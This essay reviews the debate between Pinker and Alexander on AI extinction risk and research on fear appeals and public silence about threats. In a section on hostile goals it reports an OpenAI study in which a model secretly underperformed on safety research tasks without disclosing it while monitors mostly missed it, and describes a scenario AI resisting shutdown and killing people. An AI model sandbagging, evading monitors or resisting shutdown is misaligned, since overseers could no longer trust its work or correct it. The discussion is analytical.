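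Pinker's second letter opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote for the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty while covering the prairies with factories. In mid-2030 it decides people are in its way and kills them with biological weapons. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

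Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review in Rand's voice, notes that despite their disagreements, Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous, want it regulated and oppose banning it. Alexander would, however, ban minds smarter than ours if researchers can't find a way to make them safe.

| Question | Pinker | Alexander | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
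| How far can machine intelligence go? | Every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others | Each generation beats the last, and nothing makes human ability the ceiling | Tests of future models |
| Will people keep control? | Machines need chips and electricity that people supply | People will hand control over | What companies and governments do |
| Can anyone put odds on extinction? | Such figures are "moods with decimal points" | Rough odds are better than none | Partly a matter of method |
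| Does machine suffering matter? | Concern about it is "depraved" | Doubters are like surgeons who once cut infants without anaesthesia | Partly a matter of values |

The first two questions are factual, though the facts lie in the future. The last has no bearing on whether AI will kill anyone.

### Whether AI can keep improving itself

Many forecasts of catastrophe rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better systems, which in turn design still better ones. According to Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the AI Futures Project forecast in November that an AI able to match a laboratory's own researchers would arrive in 2027.

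Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He describes an intelligent system as a mechanism that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. A biologist who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for bacteria to grow. His correspondence with another sceptic, published in Hanania's *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, began with an article on diminishing returns to intelligence.

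AI improvement speeds up only if research speed grows faster than the difficulty of each new step. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each further step is three times as hard as the one before, the following generations take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. If each step is only one and a half times as hard, they take 9 and then under 7 months, and any number of generations would fit into four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but perhaps only after the systems had far surpassed human researchers.

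Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that he needs no grander theory. He accepts that progress will level off, but sees no reason to expect it to do so just short of human ability. He points out that psychologists have found a general factor of intelligence in rats and primates, and that the AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He also reviews Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would still make mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

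Pinker has clearly lost the argument about how far the existing methods would go. His point about experiments has held up better, since a mathematician can prove a theorem without running any. But there is now some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, counted a report by METR, an independent evaluator, among the week's three biggest stories. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. One doubling isn't enough to show which of the two rates will dominate, but it makes the process harder to dismiss as science fiction.

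### Institutions as a brake

A sceptic can accept that AI is progressing rapidly and still doubt that it will transform the world overnight. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and take the prospect of automated AI research seriously. But they argue that people and organizations change slowly, and that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on this than on what AI can do.

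Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with two in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval. An AI that does the laboratory work a hundred times faster shortens the whole process to just over eight years. Going faster would require changing how hospitals recruit patients and how regulators judge evidence. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and taking over the world is an extremely open-ended task.

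The 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* begins by suggesting that people like the thesis because they want it to be true, which has no bearing on whether it is. A better reply is that slow adoption holds back only changes that need many people's consent. A hospital can refuse a new drug, but someone could release a virus without anyone's approval. AI research also happens inside a few companies that can reorganize much faster than a health service.

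The brake may still slow an AI that needs factories, drones and power stations, as the one in *AI 2027* does. People would have to build these and put a machine in charge. Pinker thinks they won't, while Alexander thinks they will, and rivalry between companies and countries gives them a reason to. Choosing between the two views means judging how people behave under competition, and a historian may know as much about that as a computer scientist.

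Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions and a society resilient enough to absorb harm when prevention fails. They have also founded a non-profit research organization. A reader who agrees with them still has reason to act, though probably not by campaigning for a halt to AI development.

### Where hostile goals would come from

Pinker has long mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", as he put it in his 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (*Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* collects responses to it). He argues that people crave power because their ancestors competed for food and mates, and that engineers have no reason to give a machine such a history. They build it for a purpose, test it, and fix or scrap it if it misbehaves. In his view, intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and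 having more of it doesn't determine a machine's goals.

Researchers who worry about AI catastrophe agree with that last step, which they call the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But then a very capable system need not be kind either. They also argue that some intermediate aims are useful for nearly any final one, which they call instrumental convergence. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep a factory's output as high as possible. The system can't do this if someone switches it off, and it could do it better with more money and electricity. It might then resist being switched off even if it had no lust for power.

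The sceptic can answer that this describes a machine with one goal and no limits. A system that completes a task and then waits for the next one gains little by resisting. Which kind of system training produces is an empirical question, and Alexander's side can point to evidence that training doesn't always produce an obedient tool. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of graded items when the work was framed as research to make AI more capable, but about 10% when similar work was framed as safety research. The model did not disclose the difference, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

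This counts against the view that an AI model can have no aims except its user's. But the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would have been right for many of the tasks. The model secretly departed from its instructions, which is part of what people worried about AI catastrophe fear, but it did not seek money, computers or control.

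### Long arguments and invented numbers

Many people distrust the case for catastrophe because it has so many steps. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, lists the premises behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, starting with the uncontroversial one that thinking minds exist. Each premise may look modest even though the conclusion is extraordinary. If six independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. At 60% each, it is under 5%. Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic to argue against desperate plans to save the world.

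The premises of arguments for AI catastrophe are rarely independent. If AI surpasses people and pursues goals that conflict with theirs, people are much more likely to lose control. If each of six steps has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 53%. There may also be several routes to disaster. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 14% chance of disaster.

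Sceptics' arguments have many steps too. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down the arguments guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so a general distrust of long arguments would favour the optimists only slightly.

How an argument's steps fit together matters more than how many it has. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave three parallel arguments that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. In one, personal AI assistants block manipulative messages as a spam filter does, and countermeasures follow new dangers as they always have. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a single nested argument. He said that controlling a superintelligence permanently would require software that stays free of bugs for a century or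 more, which nobody has ever written.

LeCun's argument works if any one of his routes to avoiding catastrophe holds, while Yampolskiy's works only if every step is true. But a message filter can't stop a virus, and a countermeasure that arrives after extinction is useless. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee safety forever, which doesn't make disaster likely, although he puts its chance at 99%.

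Harford (2026) criticizes such figures in *The problem with P(doom)*, asking why anyone vexed by so many uncertainties shouldn't "just make up a number". Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99% and LeCun puts it at practically zero, so the estimates do little to limit what anyone can believe. But distrust of all the estimates is also a reason to distrust zero, and a legislator who votes against safety tests because nobody knows the odds is still acting as if the odds were low.

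Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or central text for a critic to answer. They have reason to want one, since their critics say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that they accepted only empirical evidence, a demand that Yudkowsky had criticized years earlier. Their complaint applies less to *AI 2027* than to some other warnings, because *AI 2027* gives dates and events that readers can check.

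### Earlier prophecies of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compares AI forecasts to two famous warnings. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model to support similar fears. Recht thinks that people have long read present troubles as signs of the apocalypse, that charts and simulations only make this habit seem objective, and that any exponential curve looks frightening if extended far enough.

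The record of failed predictions of doom is a good reason to begin with a low estimate, but that estimate should still change with the evidence. Suppose a sceptic gives any new prophecy of doom a 1% chance. If she then finds evidence 20 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, her estimate should rise to about 17%. The record is also lopsided, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

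Scientists have sometimes used calculations to settle fears of catastrophe. Idle Words recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They worked out that it would not, and could trust the answer because they understood the laws governing nuclear reactions. People worried about AI can reply that nobody knows of comparable laws that predict what a more capable AI system will do.

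In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025), who belongs to the community worried about AI, proposed a fairer test: if the situation in 2028 feels much the same as it did in mid-2025, people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine expected forecasters to still be saying in 2028 that superhuman AI was just around the corner, and compared the warnings to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

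*AI 2027* gave 2027 as its most likely year, though its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project updated its model and moved its milestones to several years later than *AI 2027* had them, but by November 2026 it again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Pinker teased Alexander that 2027 was only about six weeks away. But the killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030, so that prediction can't have failed yet.

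### Why informed people differ

Experts might disagree about AI catastrophe because some know more than others. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected it to become an agent that people can't control or switch off.

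Among all respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AI that can beat humans is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed both that people overstate the risks and that researchers should be concerned. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to work on it.

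The least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with the 63%.) Field concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. That may be right, but concern could also lead to familiarity. People who worry about AI read about it, while someone who rejects the idea of machines with goals has no reason to learn the field's terms.

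The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning and engineering concepts, so greater concern did not go with greater knowledge on every measure. The sample is also limited. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

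Dismissal is a respectable minority position in a much larger survey. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and others of 1,580 AI researchers. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Just under half must have put the chance below 10%, though many of them will have put it well above zero.

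Koçak and colleagues examined what the two sides dispute. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, 82% of the pairs were contradictory, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. The speakers rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but differ over how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

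Speakers often leave premises unstated, so language models had to infer many of them, and two people checked the results for only 30 speakers. Podcast guests may also argue differently in private. Still, the results match the letters, where Pinker and Alexander mostly disagree about what will happen next.

Bringing the two sides together has done little to narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which small groups of experts who disagreed about AI risk spent months working through their differences. According to Koçak and colleagues, the experts' views barely converged, and they too disagreed mainly about causes, forecasts and ideas of intelligence and control, and less about morals. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also found it hard to name a middle ground between their own view and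 *AI 2027*. If each forecast depends on a broader picture of how technology and society work, a single new fact will seldom change it, though several years of facts might.

### If the sceptics are right

If the case for catastrophe is as weak as Pinker thinks, it is unsurprising that only 4% of Americans ranked AI among the country's two biggest issues. Researchers would not need information avoidance or socially organized denial to explain that figure, but they would have to explain why so many people tell pollsters that they are worried.

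Milder scepticism would explain almost as much. Someone who thinks she has a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe over the next 30 years is putting her risk at about one in 3,000 a year. That is roughly three times the average American's risk of dying on the road, and hardly anyone names road safety as the country's top problem. However, this comparison counts only her own death, and an AI catastrophe could kill everyone else too.

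Reasoned dismissal can't account for most of the public, since only a quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were not concerned. Not everyone who dismisses the threat has considered it first, either. At a book talk by the tech critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Wennerberg blames poor communication. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but said it as if it were a fun fact. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a 20% chance that AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year, but buried it among qualifications.

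People can also reasonably dismiss a threat without studying it by trusting someone who has, as most of us do with earthquakes and vaccines. But a layperson who trusted AI researchers as a group would not dismiss the threat, given their answers to Grace's survey. To side with Pinker instead, they would need some reason to think he is a better judge, and his forecasts about AI progress don't give them one. Even then they could not reasonably ignore the subject, because Pinker's own list of safeguards, as Robbins describes it, includes making companies pay for the harm their systems cause, which would require legislators to pass a law.

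## Whether alarming people leads to action or avoidance

Campaigners who think the sceptics are wrong about AI have to decide how frightening to make their warnings. Most explanations of inaction predict that a warning does some good if it comes with a response people believe in. They differ on the effect of a strong warning without one.

| Why people do nothing | What a strong warning without a remedy should do, compared with no warning |
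|---|---|
| Avoidance of distress or of a hard decision | Lower concern or action |
| Fatalism | Raise concern but lower action |
| Rational inattention | Raise concern and leave action about the same |
| Reasoned dismissal | Nothing, unless it contains a new argument |

Health researchers have run experiments on frightening messages for over 70 years, so most of the evidence concerns teeth, cigarettes and vaccines.

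### Lectures on tooth decay

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave first-year pupils at an American high school an illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. Some heard a mild account of what happens to neglected teeth, some a stronger one, and some a version that dwelt on serious disease. A fourth group heard about the human eye instead. A week later the pupils reported how they were looking after their teeth. The share who had moved towards the advice, minus the share who had moved away from it, was 36% after the mild lecture, 22% after the middle one and 8% after the most frightening one. The pupils who had heard about the eye showed no net change.

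According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach thought that anxious listeners may stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or protect themselves by forgetting the message or deciding that the danger is minor. Janis later made defensive avoidance part of his theory of decisions. But the most frightened pupils improved slightly more than those who heard a lecture about the eye, so the frightening lecture worked poorly, though it did not backfire.

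Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, looked for the pattern in 21 samples where researchers had compared at least three levels of fear. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones. The dental result may still describe what happens within one person. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, cite studies that tracked the same people at different levels of fear and found that persuasion rose with fear and then fell.

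### Average effects

Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found that more frightening messages had an average effect of *d* = 0.29 compared with milder ones or none. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. With an effect this size, a random person who got the more frightening message would respond better than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

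Three other meta-analyses address the question. Kim Witte, who proposed the extended parallel process model, published one with Mike Allen in 2000. Bigsby and Albarracín included only intentions and behaviour as outcomes, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. *Threatening communication* (2013), by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, and found six that qualified.

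| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Outcome | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | More or less assurance that the response works | Intentions | 0.34 |
| Witte and Allen | The same | Behaviour | 0.26 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | More or less fear, with a statement about efficacy | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined | 0.43 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | More or less fear, without one | The same | 0.21 |
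| Bigsby and Albarracín | More or less fear, with a statement that the response works | Intentions and behaviour | 0.35 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | More or less fear, without one | The same | 0.18 |
| Peters and colleagues | More or less fear, when efficacy is high | Behaviour | 0.31 |

Frightening messages were about half as effective when they left out the remedy, but on average they still helped. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear reliably made things worse. This counts against the simplest account of avoidance, in which a frightening message without a remedy drives most people away.

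However, an audience may know the remedy even if the message omits it. Smokers who read about lung cancer already know that quitting would help, but someone who reads that AI may kill everyone doesn't already know what would help.

A positive average can also hide a minority who react badly. If a message raised 70% of people's scores by 0.8 standard deviations and lowered everyone else's by 0.9, the average effect would be 0.29, the figure Tannenbaum and colleagues found. Effects varied across their samples far more than chance would explain, so such a minority is possible, although Bigsby and Albarracín found much less variation in theirs. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a review of vaccination messages, suggests that people at most risk may be the most likely to react defensively. It cites a study by Brendan Nyhan and others in which frightening material about childhood diseases strengthened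 some parents' false beliefs about vaccines.

Two other results suggest that warnings about AI would have less effect than warnings about health. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only the severity of a harm improved attitudes and intentions but may have had no effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the audience's own risk did change behaviour. Warnings of extinction describe a very severe harm, but many listeners doubt that it will happen to them. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society. Environmental and social threats resemble AI more closely than cancer does because no individual can remove them.

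### Warnings without a remedy

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argued that frightening people changes their behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances". They expect people who feel unable to cope to react defensively, as Witte's model predicts. A published reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, says their case rests on the claims that no convincing experiment shows fear changing behaviour when people lack confidence in themselves, and that smokers lack confidence that they can quit. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) lists seven replies in all.

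Both sides think that efficacy helps, so they disagree less than this suggests. Kok's side is right that the decisive experiments are scarce. Only 15 of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed varied both fear and efficacy, and only one varied people's confidence in themselves separately from their confidence in the remedy. That experiment, by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux, encouraged women to exercise. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculate that fear had a very large effect when the message gave no assurance (1.42) and none when it assured women only that they could exercise (−0.11). No theory predicts this pattern, and much of it may be chance, since each comparison had 40 women.

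Other experiments in the same collection fit the theories better. In Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella's experiment on anti-smoking messages, a stronger threat had no effect on intentions among 277 people who saw little about efficacy (−0.01) and a large effect among 278 who saw more (0.81). A sample of that size could easily have missed a small backfire, but not one much larger than 0.25. In an experiment on bulimia, fear seemed to backfire badly when efficacy was low (−0.60), but that estimate comes from 22 people and could be chance.

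Some researchers have told people outright that the recommended action is difficult and doesn't work, which comes closer to hearing that nobody knows how to control advanced AI. Bigsby and Albarracín found only eight such comparisons. People who received the more frightening message still did slightly better on average (0.17). Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that one possible reason is that researchers write frightening messages more persuasively than milder ones.

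Alarm seems to have little effect on what most people do when they see no useful response, as rational inattention predicts. Witte and Allen found that messages combining a strong threat with weak efficacy produced the most defensive reactions, such as dismissing the message, and this is the best support in the meta-analyses for avoidance. But people can dismiss a message as exaggerated and still do no less than before.

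### What people intend and what they do

Most of these experiments measured what people thought or intended. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a flipchart with a frightening section led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without it.

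In about four-fifths of the samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded the delay, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message. The effect was no smaller in the 27 samples with a delay of more than two weeks, but those studies may have differed in other ways.

Fear by itself may also be poor at producing the right action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety experiments, discusses the psychologist Roy Baumeister's idea that people learn from emotions mostly through feedback. For example, a driver who frightens himself by overtaking on a bend learns not to overtake on the next one. People can't learn this way from a threat that has never happened.

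Participants in nearly all these experiments had little choice about seeing the message. Outside a laboratory, people who expect bad news can avoid it, like the investors who stopped logging in to their accounts after the market fell. The experiments therefore show how people react to a warning they have seen, but they would miss most of the information avoidance that might keep people from seeing it.

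### Headlines about extinction

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the largest experiments on warnings about AI, which they report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific between February and June 2024, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Participants saw five headlines with opening paragraphs about either AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

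The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.28 in the first experiment (about 7% of the scale's range) and 0.25 in the third (about 6%). On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, it rose by 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

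This change is small and goes in the opposite direction from what avoidance predicts. The design offered readers nothing obvious to do, so readers who were protecting themselves from fear should have played the danger down. The result fits rational inattention. It can also fit reasoned dismissal, since someone who had dismissed the threat without hearing that experts worry about it could sensibly revise their estimate a little.

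Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but in the larger third experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. If people had a limited capacity for worry, worrying more about extinction should have made them worry less about other things.

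The researchers surveyed each participant only once, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. They also asked some participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article does not report how many signed. Alarm could also affect behaviour that a count of signatures would miss. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) proposes that people who notice how fast AI and its rules are changing may use AI more cautiously.

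### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares people's views before and after they heard the full argument. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same questions before and after, and matched both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people who came.

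The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the shift, because people chose from seven bands and the median moved up by one band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

Those who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people in that group, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference arose during the evening. One would expect this if the newcomers had simply not paid attention before, since the arguments were new to them but familiar to the experts.

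The audience did not seem to become fatalistic either. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But agreeing with a statement requires no action. The question about the odds also asked people to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, so someone could answer 70% and still expect governments to intervene.

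The sample is nearly the opposite of what a test for avoidance needs, because people who couldn't bear the subject had presumably stayed at home. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. Some may have left early because they were upset, but they could just as easily have been bored or had a train to catch.

Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard a calmer speaker, so the arguments may have persuaded people without the alarm. Listeners may also have wanted to agree with a speaker they had just met, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was assessing his own talk, and the second survey came at the end of the same event. It is not known whether the newcomers still believed in June what they had said in March, or whether they acted on it.

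### Extinction against jobs and children

Campaigners also have to choose which danger to describe. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and had to pick the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

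Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about extinction came last overall. The extinction messages ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. They concede that they are only inferring that the theory applies to AI. Their own results fit the theory poorly, because weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and focus groups discussing AI and children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions on health messages and found support for none.

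Another of their explanations is more convincing. People engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and hardly anyone can do that with a hostile superintelligence. This would make extinction a low-salience issue. Parents, by contrast, already have reasons to think about what a chatbot says to their child, and they can do something about it that evening.

The ranking can't show that warnings of extinction fail, because one of the 18 messages would come last even if all of them made people more likely to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't include a group that saw no message or give anyone a petition to sign. Even the top-ranked theme may not lead to political action, since people in the focus groups tended to see keeping a job as their own responsibility and to think they should meet it by retraining.

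Later polls have also weakened part of their argument. They surveyed people over two days in October 2025 and noted that years of warnings had produced no strong growth in worry about extinction. Worry has since risen among American liberals. The polls can't show that warnings caused the rise, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people recoil from the subject.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with jobs and children, then press for laws that would also reduce the larger danger, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners can also talk about extinction without drawing concern away from present harms. A demand for safety tests would also give frightened readers a response to support, which the health experiments suggest is more useful than frightening them further. But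 Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a system that escapes human control.

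## Whether communities are silent about AI risk

A warning spreads only if the people it persuades repeat it. A community may be quiet about a threat because its members are worried but collectively avoid the subject, or because they are not worried. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how worried people are in private and how worried they think others are.

### Feeling alone in a majority

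In pluralistic ignorance, a group is mistaken about what most of its members think. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, give the example of college students who overestimate how common and desirable drinking is among their fellow students. A student who drinks to fit in then gives the others more evidence for this mistaken belief.

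A community can become silent through a spiral of silence. According to *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025), people are less likely to voice an opinion when they believe they are in the minority, so others hear it less and think it is even rarer.

Suppose 60 of the 100 people in an office are worried about AI and 40 are not. In one month, half of the unworried mention the subject at lunch, but only a quarter of the worried do. Their colleagues hear 20 people make light of the danger and 15 take it seriously, so the worried seem to be 43% of those with a view. The worried feel outnumbered, and the next month only six of them speak. If 20 of the unworried speak again, the worried seem to be 23%, although nobody has changed their mind.

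Silence about a threat and misjudging how many others worry about it can also occur separately. Neighbours in Bygdaby shook their heads together over the warm winter, so they probably knew that others were troubled and still let the subject drop. People can also misjudge how many others are worried when everybody talks freely, because they are bad at guessing percentages.

AI extinction is a likely subject for a spiral of silence because anyone who raises it risks looking foolish. PauseAI says that people laughed on camera when someone first raised it at the White House, and that those who call for a pause risk being seen as extremists. Nate Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners pick up the speaker's attitude, so people who sound ashamed of their worry teach others to treat it as shameful.

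Yudkowsky made a related point about fire alarms, which Katja Grace (2021) explains. He argued that an alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for getting up. It does little to inform people of a fire. He thought no advance in AI would make it socially acceptable in this way to show alarm openly.

### Guessing what the neighbours think

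Most research on such mistakes about global threats concerns climate change. Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what share of the country worried about climate change and what share supported each of four policies. On each question, between 79% and 88% of them guessed too low. The guesses bunched around 25% and 50%, although 75% would have been much closer to the true figures. People estimated opinion in their own state no more accurately than opinion nationwide, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all thought supporters were a minority.

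A survey of nearly 130,000 people by Peter Andre and others found the same thing elsewhere. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that 69% of people in 125 countries were willing to give 1% of their income to address climate change, but people guessed on average that only 43% were. People guessed too low in every country, according to Our World in Data. *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds* (Oxford Martin School) reports that people attending a United Nations environment assembly guessed too low by about as much as the general public.

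Kevin Tiede and colleagues compared what people said with what they did. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, describes their surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, participants said whether they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then got the chance to do so. The table also includes a result from a separate American study by Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*.

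| What people guessed about | True share | Average guess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who worry about climate change | 66% | 43% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Americans who support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Americans who support renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Americans who think people should try to fight global warming | 79% | 61% | Andre and colleagues |
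| People in 125 countries willing to give 1% of their income | 69% | 43% | Powdthavee and Geiger |
| Participants who said they would give 1% to WWF | 37% | 34% | Milligan |
| Participants who gave it | 4% | 23% | Milligan |

The last row points to a more ordinary explanation than a taboo. Tiede and colleagues found that people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. A straight line through the two WWF results would put the average guess at about 44% when the truth is 66%, which is almost exactly what the Americans in Sparkman's study guessed about worry. The line is a rough guide drawn from two points, and it fails for the 79% in the fourth row, where it predicts 48% and people guessed 61%. But it shows that a gap of 20 points or more need not mean that people are hiding their views.

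### Whether correcting the mistake changes anything

If worried people hold back because they feel alone, they should do more once they learn that others share their concern. Andre, Boneva and colleagues tested this in April 2021 by asking 6,000 Americans to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming. The researchers carried out the choices of a few participants picked at random, so the money was real. They told some participants beforehand that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, and others that 79% think people should. The first group gave $12 (4.7%) more than a group that received neither figure, and the second gave $16 (6.3%) more. Both also became more supportive of climate policies. The effect was largest among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous, some of whom may have been surprised to learn that they were in the minority.

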